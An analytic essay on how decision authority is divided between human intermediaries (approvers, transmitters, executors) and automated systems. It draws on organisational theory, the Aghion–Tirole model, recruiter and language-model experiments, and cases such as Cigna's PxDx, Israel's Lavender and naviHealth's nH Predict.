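# Human intermediaries who carry out automated decisions: how effective authority is divided between people and systems

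## Formal authority, effective authority and the people in between

A human intermediary is a person who approves, passes on or physically carries out what an automated system has decided or recommended. Examples include managers who sign dismissals generated by software and police officers who serve a warrant that began as a database match. The law or an organisation's rules usually give some person the right to decide, but software does much of the selecting, ranking and scoring, and the people who configured it may work in another building or for another company. Writers on management, sociology, law and political philosophy have studied how power over the outcome is divided between these people and the software.

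In a simple example, a retail chain tells its branches to cut staff. A program scores the forty employees of one branch on sales per hour, lateness and absence, and sends the branch manager the names of the five lowest scorers. The manager signs five dismissal letters and hands them out the same afternoon. Under the chain's rules, only the branch manager may dismiss branch staff, so the manager's signature makes the letters valid, even though the program picked the five employees.

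Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overturn a decision, and the manager holds it. Effective authority is the power to settle the outcome in practice. Economists call it real authority, after a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which it tends to go to whoever has the information. The term "system owner" refers to the people or organisation that choose a system's goals, data, thresholds and rules of use. In the shop, the system owner is unlikely to be one person. A finance director may have fixed the number five, a personnel department may have decided how much a late arrival counts, and the software firm may have set whatever the other two left unchanged.

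The gap between formal and effective authority is older than computing. Follett, an American management writer of the early twentieth century, complained that phrases such as "final authority" were left over from former days and did not describe how many plants ran. Software makes the gap harder to see. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade compare machine learning with the paperwork of older bureaucracies and find that both sort people in similar ways, but that the people behind machine learning disappear behind an "algorithmic curtain". Managers could telephone a personnel officer whose list they disliked, but they may not know whom to call about a score.

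### Whose different judgement would have changed the outcome?

To help locate effective authority, we can ask whether the outcome would have changed if one party had judged differently and everything else had stayed the same. In a case where five people lost their jobs, we would ask whether the same five would still have lost them.

Suppose the manager had thought the third person on the list was a good worker. In one version of the chain, the manager strikes out the name, adds a line of reasons, and the change stands. This is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output. Because an override would succeed, the manager has effective authority over that name even in a year when they strike out nobody. In another version, the manager cannot complete the form without a replacement name, the letters must go out within a day, and head office reverses most changes. The manager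 has the same formal right in both versions, but in the second their opinion hardly affects the outcome.

Suppose that a different five employees would have ranked last if the personnel department had given lateness half the weight. The department could then have changed the outcome by setting a different rule, although nobody in it has heard of any of the five. With a simple scoring formula, the department could have worked out the names by hand. But if a model has learned its weights from past personnel records, the people who configured it may be unable to predict whom it will rank last, and then nobody judges these particular employees at any point. Whether authority has then passed to the system or to nobody in particular is partly a question of words. It is less so when the weights are a vendor's defaults that nobody at the chain reviewed, because many people could have changed the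 outcome and none of them made a decision about it.

The test is easy to misapply in two ways. One is to read too much into agreement between the person and the system. A manager who signs every list may have checked each name and agreed, or may not have looked, and the signatures would be the same. The other is to stop the test too early. If the branch manager declines and an area manager signs the same five letters the next morning, the refusal has only delayed the letters and changed who signed them.

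Approval is also only one kind of authority. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026), a framework for research teams that include AI systems, separates permission to propose, approve, execute, redirect, stop and escalate. Whoever controls which options and evidence reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without having the right to approve it. In the shop, five of the forty names reach the manager, who can remove any of the five but has little way of noticing that someone left off the list should have been on it.

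Zheng and colleagues argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone more senior. Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, and the person who signs may be blamed for results they could not control. Zheng and colleagues do not think an explanation or a confidence score is enough, because such information has not reliably improved the joint performance of people and systems. Their conditions are a design proposal, not a finding about how often approval is a formality, but they apply readily to the shop manager, who would need the attendance records behind the scores, time to read them, and somewhere to send an objection.

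### Approvers, transmitters and executors

The shop manager both signed and delivered the letters. Larger organisations split this work among several people, who differ in what they could still withhold.

An approver's signature makes a decision formally valid, and the approver can withhold it. An approver can also delay the decision, demand the underlying records or refer the case to someone more senior. These milder steps matter because an approver can take them when they doubt the system's output but cannot show that it is wrong.

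A transmitter announces and explains a decision that is already valid, as when a team leader tells the night shift that three of them are leaving. The decision doesn't need the transmitter's signature, but the transmitter can decline to endorse it. Workers may respond differently to a team leader who says "head office has decided this and I cannot tell you why" than to one who claims to have weighed the matter personally. A transmitter can also mention what the official message leaves out, such as a right of appeal. These choices do little to stop a decision, since an email can replace the announcement, but they affect whether the people who receive it believe it, contest it or accept it without protest.

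Signing alone does not make someone an approver. The United States Court of Military Appeals (1954) had no doubt that letter orders signed by an assistant adjutant came from the general. It quoted an earlier decision that set two conditions for finding that a soldier has violated an intermediate officer's order. The officer must have authority to issue the order in his own name, and must issue it as his own and not as the superior's representative. In the terms used here, the assistant adjutant was a transmitter. The shop manager would meet both conditions, because the chain's rules confer the power to dismiss and the letters go out in the manager's name, so by that standard the dismissals are the manager's. But the court was deciding whose order it was, which is a question of formal authority, and the counterfactual test can give a different answer on the same facts.

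An executor physically carries out a decision, like the guard who takes the pass and walks the employee to the door, the bailiff who changes the lock or the soldier who fires. Executors often have no formal authority over the decision, but they can withhold the act, and if no one else will perform it, the decision isn't carried out. Refusal, an intermediary's decision not to carry out an instruction, therefore gives an executor a kind of effective authority that isn't shown on organisation charts. This authority is narrow. The guard can prevent this removal but cannot choose whom the firm dismisses instead, and loses even that power if a second guard is on duty and willing to act.

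The possibility of human refusal also disappears if a machine takes over the act. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review research on delegation and report that handing a task to a machine can make dishonesty easier, because an artificial agent may carry out instructions that a human proxy might reject. An access system that cancels five passes at midnight keeps the holders out without a guard who might object.

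### Authority as something the recipient grants

In management theory, the idea that a guard or a clerk holds part of the power behind an order dates back at least to *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) by Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive. Isomura (2021), in *The Theory of Authority and Communication*, explains that Barnard held that authority comes from the consent of individuals and defined it as the character of a communication that makes an organisation's contributors accept it. On this definition, an order that its recipients reject has no authority, whatever the sender's rank.

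Barnard gave four conditions for accepting an order. The recipient must understand it, believe it consistent with the organisation's purpose, believe it compatible with their own interests as a whole, and be able to comply. Most orders fall within what he called a zone of indifference, in which people comply without consciously questioning the authority behind the order, and incentives can widen this zone, as the management reference site Managers-Net notes in its summary of his work.

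The political scientist Herbert Simon built on Barnard in *Administrative Behavior* (1947). For Simon, a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour without independently examining its merits. A subordinate who examines a proposal and comes to agree with it has instead been persuaded.

Simon wrote about human superiors, but his distinction fits the shop closely. A manager who opens the attendance records, weighs the five cases and agrees with the list has taken advice, while one who signs without looking has treated the list as an authority, even if no company rule requires obedience to it. On this view, automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, is one way a recommendation gains authority that nobody formally gave it.

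The acceptance view also explains why intermediaries matter. A ranking on a server leads to someone losing a job only when the manager accepts it, the team leader passes it on and the guard acts on it. Each of them receives something that functions as an order and could decline it.

It seems generous to call the guard's compliance acceptance when the guard complies to avoid losing the job. Barnard's third condition partly answers this objection, because recipients weigh the threat of dismissal among their interests, and reluctant compliance counts as acceptance in his sense. But the theory then only identifies the people on whom an order depends. It gives no reason to expect them to refuse, and one refusal may change nothing where replacements are plentiful.

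### Algocracy

A stronger challenge to Barnard comes from the sociology of software. Aneesh's *Technologically Coded Authority*, a 2002 Stanford working paper, uses the word "algocracy" for the rule of the algorithm in the workplace. It distinguishes algocracy from bureaucracy, which governs through official positions and needs people to accept its rules, and from surveillance, which governs by monitoring people through a supervisor or a log file. Algocracy governs through code, which shapes the working environment so that only the prescribed action is possible. The paper's example is a bank teller filling in a form on a screen, who cannot put an address where the telephone number goes. The teller does not need to regard the rule as legitimate, because the software offers no alternative to compare it with.

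If Aneesh is right, authority no longer depends on acceptance, and the intermediary is no longer important. Aneesh presented the argument as mainly theoretical, with illustrations from about fifty formal interviews and a similar number of informal ones, conducted in 1999 and 2000 with programmers and executives at some twenty firms in the United States and India. The teller example supports a narrower claim than the one about authority in general. A template controls the format of an entry but not whether it is true, so a teller can still type a false number in the right box. The teller can also decline to serve the customer. Authority exercised through code can do without acceptance as long as the process stays inside the software. When the process needs a person to sign something, talk to someone or do physical work, authority again depends on that person's acceptance, as Barnard argued.

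Aneesh, in *Global Labor* (2009), later compared algocracy with two familiar ways of organising work: markets coordinate through price, bureaucracies through legal rules and algocracies through programming. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher adopts the term for public decisions. He applies it to systems in which algorithms collect and organise the data for decisions and so structure and constrain how people in the system deal with one another, with the data and with the public. He excludes the scenario in which computers seize control of government and pursue their own interests. An algocratic system can operate inside an ordinary ministry, with human supervisors in their usual posts.

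Danaher worries that people will adopt such systems because they reach better outcomes than human officials do, and will lose the ability to take part in public decisions or to understand them. He distinguishes this concern from that of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who asked chiefly who owns and controls the code. A tax authority might own its software and employ everyone who configured it, yet still have no official able to explain why the software selected a particular household for audit. An official who does not understand the reasons for a recommendation is badly placed to tell when it is wrong.

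### Systems that inform a decision and systems that settle it

Danaher borrows three terms from the debate on military drones. With a human in the loop, the system acts only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can override it. With humans out of the loop, nobody oversees the system or can override it. He applies the terms to tax enforcement, where an on-the-loop system might continuously sift records and issue recommendations, arrest warrants or court summonses, and human agents would then choose whether to carry them out.

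These labels describe where a person stands in the process but not how much their judgement counts. Danaher observes that people may review and scrutinise an algorithm's recommendations or act as "mere implementers" of them. Under the counterfactual test, a system informs a decision if a person who disagreed with its output would, in the ordinary course of work, get a different outcome. It settles the decision if the outcome would follow the output anyway. Many arrangements fall in between, because the person has some discretion, or room to choose among permitted actions, but disagreeing with the system can take time, require paperwork or damage their reputation.

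The same software can do either, as Yasseri and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical system that recommends how to allocate work. In one arrangement, staff may question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify departing from them. Only the rule about who must give reasons differs. The technology is no better in the second arrangement, and staff need not trust it more, since an employer can require them to follow outputs they distrust.

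In the shop, that rule might be one sentence in the managers' handbook. If managers only have to consider the list, the branch manager's view of the third employee may well save that employee's job. If they must give written grounds for every departure from the list, with a copy to the area office, the list will usually stand. The system owner sets the rules of use, and neither the program nor the branch manager can change them. Someone at head office can therefore move effective authority away from the branch without changing the manager's formal right to dismiss or the program's code.

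## How authority moves to whoever has the information

Head office can take control from a branch manager by changing who must give reasons, but the manager can also lose control without any change to the rules. A manager who has less information about the forty employees than the scoring program uses may sign its list because signing is the best choice. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled this situation between people, such as boards and executives, or supervisors and workers.

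### The model step by step

A principal holds the formal authority and hires an agent to find a project. At least three projects are possible, and they look identical until someone investigates. For each party, at least one project is so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal's favourite project brings her a profit B, and the agent's favourite brings him a private benefit b, such as an easier job or better career prospects.

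The principal and the agent both investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E and the agent does so with probability e; otherwise, they learn nothing. If the principal knows, she picks her favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent knows, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts it because it is worth something to her on average and her alternatives are a blind choice or no project. If neither knows, no project goes ahead. The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he knows and she does not. He then has real, or effective, authority, although she could overrule him at any time.

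The congruence parameter α, which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the agent's favourite project suits the principal. When that project goes ahead, her average profit is αB. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that they prefer the same project.

If g(E) is what investigating costs her, the principal's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E). She gets B when she knows the projects and eαB, on average, when she relies on the agent. A little more checking is worth the difference between the two, so she checks up to the point where that difference equals the marginal cost:

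(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side falls when α or e rises, so she checks less if the agent shares her aims or more often has an answer. Neither response requires laziness or misplaced trust, which distinguishes her from someone with automation bias.

Aghion and Tirole add in a footnote that the principal's formal right is useless to her only under certain payoffs. If one of the projects would harm her and the agent can prove which one, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules it out. Similarly, a shop manager who has not studied the five cases could refuse to sign until the personnel department shows that nobody on the list is on protected leave. The manager would then have influenced the outcome without knowing which five employees to choose.

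### A worked example

In this example, the branch manager is the principal, the scoring program is the agent, and each possible set of five dismissals is a project. We assume that B = 1, α = 0.6, and the cost of checking is cE²/2, where a higher c means checking is harder. The marginal cost is then cE, and the condition above gives E = (1 − 0.6e)/c.

The example holds the program's e fixed, unlike the original model. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent chooses how hard to work, and works harder when the principal interferes less. A program ranks staff as well as its data allow, no matter how closely the manager reads the result.

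| Program has an answer (e) | Difficulty of checking (c) | Manager decides (E) | Program's choice stands, (1 − E)e | Neither has an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 12% | 80% | 9% |

The manager has the same formal right in every row. Between the first and second rows only the program improves, perhaps because the chain has bought better attendance data. If the manager had kept checking as before, the program's share would have risen from 15% to 27%. The other 22 percentage points of the increase come from the manager's decision to check less.

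In the third row, checking is four times as hard. The manager's attention would fall by the same amount if checking stayed as easy but head office sent four lists instead of one. In Aghion and Tirole's version with several subordinates, the marginal cost of checking any one of them depends on the principal's total attention, and with this cost function four tasks cut E to a quarter. They list such overload and urgent deadlines among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority.

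The manager has no reason to resist the better program. After subtracting the effort of checking, the manager's expected payoff rises from about 0.55 in the first row to 0.65 in the second. This payoff doesn't count the interests of the employees, who may care a good deal whether anyone looked at their records.

The override rate is a poor measure of these shifts. The manager overrides the program in a share E × e × (1 − α) of cases, where α is the chance that the two prefer the same five people. This share is 14%, 17% and 4% in the three rows. From the first row to the second, it rises only slightly, while the program's share of decisions more than triples.

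### Why an organisation might want a less reliable AI

Some organisations can set an AI's influence directly. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) combines an AI's recommendation with an independently validated one, using a weight between 0 and 1 that the organisation's policy adjusts as evidence about the AI changes. He tests the policy on simulations and historical market data, where a formula can combine the two recommendations. When a person has to sign off on the decision, the organisation has less control over the weight, because it depends partly on how much that person chooses to find out.

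Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. The organisation is now the principal, and it gives the final say to either a human agent or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's preferred project with a known probability and without effort, whereas the human has to work to learn anything. In the shop, head office would be the organisation and the branch manager would be the human agent.

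If the AI has the final say, what the human learns matters only when the AI has found nothing. If the human has the final say, what they learn always matters, and the AI's recommendation is a fallback for when they learn nothing. Suppose the AI finds an answer 80% of the time and its choice gives the human half the benefit of their own favourite. The reward for learning is then 0.2 of the full benefit under AI authority (1 − 0.8) and 0.6 under human authority (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). If the burden of effort rises with its square, as in Athey and colleagues' illustration, the human works three times as hard under human authority.

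A more reliable AI reduces human effort under either arrangement, and the organisation can lose more from the reduced effort than it gains from the AI. In the same illustration, when the AI is in charge and finds the answer with probability r, the organisation's payoff is r + (1 − r)²α, in units of B. If α is 0.9, meaning that the human's aims are close to the organisation's, the payoff is 0.9 with no AI and about 0.72 with an AI that finds the answer 44% of the time. The payoff returns to 0.9 only when the AI's reliability reaches about 89%, so the organisation would do better with no AI than with a less reliable one.

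This result depends on people cutting their effort sharply as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues prove that the organisation always prefers a better AI if effort responds only weakly, or if the human's aims are far enough from the organisation's. A perfect AI should have the final say in any case. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which the organisation biases towards choices the human dislikes so that the human works harder to avoid falling back on them.

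The paper contains no data, but it predicts that if the shop's head office makes the list binding, managers will learn less about their staff and be less able to help when the program's records are missing or wrong.

### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people work less when they have a better system. In his model, a recruiter decides for each candidate whether to rely on the AI's signal or spend effort C reading the file, which reveals for certain whether the candidate is good. If C is 0.2, the recruiter reads the file only when the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between 20% and 80%. A more precise AI leaves fewer cases in that range, so the recruiter reads fewer files and misses some of the AI's remaining mistakes. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI can therefore fall as the AI improves, before rising again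 as the AI approaches perfection.

For the experiment, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. They charged an average of about $40 an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an OECD survey of adult skills that had tested the same people in mathematics, so Dell’Acqua could check every decision against a measured score.

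He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The instructions included the accuracy of the recruiter's AI. Recruiters first assessed four applications alone and eight with the AI's help, and received feedback on all twelve. They then assessed 32 more without feedback. The main analysis uses those 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which gives 5,184 assessments.

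Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 85% system about 19, and those with the 75% system about 30. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, did not differ significantly between the 85% and 75% systems.

Recruiters followed the 85%-accurate system in about 74% of cases and the 75%-accurate system in about 53%. Some of that gap would exist even if nobody deferred to the AI, because recruiters who are usually right agree more often with a more accurate system. A recruiter who was right 72% of the time and whose errors were unrelated to the AI's would match the better system in about 65% of cases and the worse one in about 61%. The observed gap is 21 points, far more than this four-point difference, so recruiters probably relied more on the better system.

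The evidence is weaker for the paper's headline claim, that recruiters with the better AI were less accurate. Without AI, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time. The 75% system raised this by 3.1 percentage points and the 85% system by 2.1, and the difference between the two is well within chance (p = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, recruiters with the 75% system scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the 85% system, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

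In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique on his blog, Collins (2024) uses the same figures to argue for removing recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. Recruiters using the 85% accurate system were right only 74.4% of the time, so the system would have done better without them. The results also fit poorly with Dell'Acqua's assumption that effort leads to the right answer, since recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

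Collins also points out that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. They described one system as performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have caused some of the effect. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic that the differences in time and effort would.

The results on time and effort are more relevant to who decides, and they support Aghion and Tirole's prediction that people check less when the other party is better informed. They do not show that a worse AI produces better decisions. The experiment also provides little evidence about how recruiters work with current language models, because software engineers had built both imperfect systems for an earlier study.

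In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. This resembles the weighing of costs and benefits in Aghion and Tirole's model. But some participants noticed only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One recalled that an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A model in which people choose how much to check will not predict such lapses, because they are not choices. These findings rest on self-reports, whereas Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's accuracy and measured effort.

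### Control of the menu

So far the person who investigates has been able to learn about every option, but the shop manager receives only five of the forty names and cannot learn about the rest. Even in Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has some control over which options the principal sees, because he chooses which of the projects he has studied to report. The principal can ignore his selection if she learns about all the projects herself, but not if she only checks the ones he reports.

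A system can narrow a decision in several ways before a person sees it. It can select the cases, as when a tax office's software flags some households and no official opens the other files. It can limit the options, for example by offering "dismiss" and "retain" but not "move to another branch". It can also frame the choice by ranking people or labelling one of them "high risk". In each case the person may still decide freely and carefully among the remaining possibilities.

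*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a small test of how a shortlist affects judgement. People answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, some of them after seeing its top two answers. The shortlist raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. The shortlist therefore gave people little reliable help with the AI's mistakes, where an organisation most needs a second judgement. When participants saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

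Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. Companies that rent a language model also inherit limits on its advice that the vendor has trained into it. They can rewrite their prompts and procedures, but they cannot retrain the model. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which the company delegates judgement to a system whose limits the vendor controls.

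The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations a system can realistically produce under those limits. It contains every pattern of recommendations within a certain distance of the system's neutral starting point, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. The more a system leans towards one option at the start, the further it must be able to move before it favours the other. The minimum distance is about 0.51 units for a system that initially picks an option 90% of the time and 2.76 for one that picks it 99.9% of the time.

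Nobody outside the vendor can observe the limit directly, so Park tested for its effects. He wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with two options. One option fitted the values vendors publish for their models, and the other served a legitimate business aim. In one dilemma, tests at a food company find contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue and monitor. Park put each dilemma to four models 50 times in neutral terms, and 50 times under each of three pressures: duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and competition. The models were OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it follow instructions and the vendor's values.

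When the dilemmas were put in neutral terms, the untrained Llama favoured the option that fitted vendors' values in 10 of 20, the trained Llama in 19, and the two commercial models in all 20. Park then found that pressure reversed that preference in 20 of 30 tests for the untrained Llama, 5 of 57 for the trained Llama, 15 of 60 for the GPT model and 1 of 60 for Claude. Neither commercial model reversed its preference in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty.

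The comparison between the two Llamas is the strongest part of this evidence because only their later training differs. It shows that training can make a system's advice much harder to change. Park's further claim, that better prompting cannot solve the problem, goes beyond the test, which applied short, generic pressures to small models. Steady advice may also be what a company wants, as in the contamination case. Each question already contained both options, so the experiment measured which one the models endorsed, not which options they would have proposed. No human decision-makers took part, so it does not show how often managers would have followed the advice.

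### Whose preferences a scoring program carries

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model prefers some projects to others and works harder when his choice is more likely to prevail. A scoring program gets no benefit from having one employee dismissed instead of another, so some of the model does not apply to it.

The agent's incentive to work is the part of Aghion and Tirole's model that most clearly does not apply to a program. In the model, an organisation does best when its principals are somewhat overloaded, because agents who expect little interference show more initiative. A program has no initiative to encourage, so this argument for overloading managers no longer holds. If head office sends each manager more lists, it loses some of their checking and gets no extra effort from the program.

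The principal's side of the model still applies. A manager who knows less than the program still has reason to accept its list, and has less reason to check as the program improves. Congruence, however, now measures how good the program's choice is, on average, by the manager's own standards. The choice may fall short because the data are poor or because the system owner set goals that the manager does not share.

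If those goals are the owner's, the case is closer to the original model. Suppose head office cares mainly about sales per hour, while the manager wants to keep the people who train new staff. In the example, head office's priorities then prevail in 49% of cases, even though the manager has the right to decide. Head office can also raise that share by paying for better data. Like the human agent in the original model, it has more to gain from doing so when managers check less.

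In the shop, real authority moves up to head office, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's main case it moves down to a better-informed subordinate. Head office gave branch managers the right to dismiss staff, but the list lets it recover much of the choice without withdrawing that right. Aghion and Tirole suggest that owners may leave layoffs to managers because managers' aims lie between those of owners and workers, which limits what workers can expect to lose. Workers get that protection only if managers use their own judgement.

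Sometimes a program's leanings don't reflect anyone's goals. In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llamas to rank five groups with competing claims on a company. The untrained model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. For the trained model, the figures were 28% and 42%. Both models were about equally far from treating the groups the same. Park attributes the untrained model's ranking to the text it learned from and the trained model's ranking to the vendor's training objectives. If Park is right, nobody chose the first ranking, and the vendor's choices shaped the second, possibly without the vendor ever considering how customers should rank against shareholders.

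A manager who cannot easily check the advice has the same reason to accept it from either model, so the manager loses some effective authority in both cases. Someone else gains that authority only if they chose the model's leaning or knowingly left it in place.

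## Why people who may overrule a system rarely do

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who learns that the agent has picked the wrong project overrules him. Finding out takes effort, but overruling has no further drawback. In real organisations, it often does. A branch manager may have read the attendance records and be sure that the third person on the list should stay, but overruling the system may mean missing a deadline, spoiling a performance figure, writing a justification or answering for the result. If these consequences are bad enough, the manager will sign a list they believe is wrong. The system owner usually determines many of the consequences, so a low override rate may reflect decisions at head office more than the attitudes of the people who sign.

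### Seconds per case

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reviewed internal records of PxDx, a claims system at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna staff had listed the illnesses for which the company would cover each test or treatment. Software flagged claims that did not match the list, and company doctors signed the denials. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctors held the formal authority. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

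Former Cigna doctors said they signed off on batches of flagged claims without opening the patient files, and one described clearing fifty denials in ten seconds. To disagree with a single denial, a doctor would have had to stop and look up the patient, and the volume left little time for that. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent forty hours a week on nothing else, she would have had about ten seconds for each. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

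The savings depended on this speed. Former executives told ProPublica that ordinarily processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. Doctors would need 100 hours to issue 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each, but 25,000 hours at five minutes each, and the company would then have lost much of its reason for using the system.

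Most of the effective authority therefore lay with the people who edited the list. In 2014, Cigna considered listing a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. Its staff estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and the company added the test. Leaving it off would have changed thousands of outcomes that a doctor with doubts could change only one file at a time.

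Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors examined claims before rejecting them, and that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures. ProPublica also reported that a congressional committee asked the company for documents in 2023. The Hospitalist described a suit by two Cigna members in California. Cigna was still fighting a case over PxDx in late September 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter article by a critic of the industry.

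Israeli officers reportedly did little to check the outputs of Lavender, a system the army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. An investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, excerpted by Longreads (2024), reported that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One unnamed source spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. This check would not catch a man listed by mistake. According to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, other officers told the Guardian that their superiors kept demanding more targets, and one felt reduced to "a stamp of approval".

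The army disputes this account. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify every target independently and require a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, examines the conflict between the two accounts. They may conflict less than they seem to, because the army was describing its rules while the officers were describing their daily practice. A requirement to verify each target independently means little if officers have only twenty seconds to do it. But the twenty-second figure comes from one anonymous person, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the +972 report.

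### Targets tied to the forecast

Unlike Cigna's doctors, case managers at naviHealth often knew their patients. UnitedHealth Group owns naviHealth, which manages nursing-home care for insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to American public insurance for older and disabled people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, forecasts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing the patient with six million others in a database. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated how staff used the forecasts, in a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

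According to internal documents, case managers had a target of keeping stays within 3% of the forecast days in 2022 and within less than 1% in 2023. NaviHealth calculated the figure across patients, so if the algorithm forecast a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days in total.

A 1% margin leaves little room for an unusual patient. One case manager told STAT about a list of 27 patients, one of whom had a forecast stay of 17 days. If all 27 had the same forecast, their stays would total 459 days, and the margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. A nursing-home association described a patient whose forecast stay was 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Those extra days alone would be more than three times the group's margin. The 2023 target also counted unusually short stays, which would offset some of the extra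 days.

Such a target would be hard for one person to meet even if the forecast were accurate. If stays varied around the forecast with a standard deviation of eight days, the total for 27 patients would have a standard deviation of about 42 days, or 9%. A case manager who never influenced a stay would exceed the 1% margin by chance almost half the time. Across many thousands of patients, these variations would largely cancel out.

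It therefore matters whether naviHealth applied the target to its whole workforce or to each employee. A spokesperson told STAT that the target rested on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not govern any individual patient's care. But STAT found the target in a document listing a case manager's personal goals, and former case managers said supervisors held them to it. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

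Case managers recommended either more care or a denial of payment, and a physician reviewer decided. Lynch told angry families that she was just a "middleman". The target still affected which requests the physicians saw, because case managers who asked for an extension put their own figures at risk, and some did not ask. Former staff said the reviewers turned down most of the requests they received. In 2021, a supervisor told employees that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said that naviHealth was unaware of such complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document.

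UnitedHealth says that medical directors make all adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that it neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. Medical directors may sign the decisions, but if the former employees are right, managers largely determined the outcomes by turning the tool's forecast into a target. Several employees considered the algorithm itself helpful and said they had been freer to depart from it before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020.

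The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit". A federal judge dismissed several claims but let two contract claims proceed, because the company had promised in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the purpose of nH Predict and on the pay and evaluation of care coordinators and medical directors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company does not have to produce the source code. The court has not yet decided whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions.

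The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class-action certification and required the case to be ready for trial by December 2027. Those dates may change. The court issued a further *Scheduling Order* (2026) on 1 September that let UnitedHealth amend its answer, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other changes. NaviHealth has operated as Home & Community Care since 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

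### The work of disagreeing

Even without a target, people may be reluctant to overrule a system if disagreeing requires a page of reasons while agreeing takes one click. Polish job centres worked roughly this way from 2014. A clerk interviewed each unemployed person and entered the answers into a computer, which assigned the person to one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the centre could offer, and people in the third profile, supposedly the furthest from finding work, could get very little.

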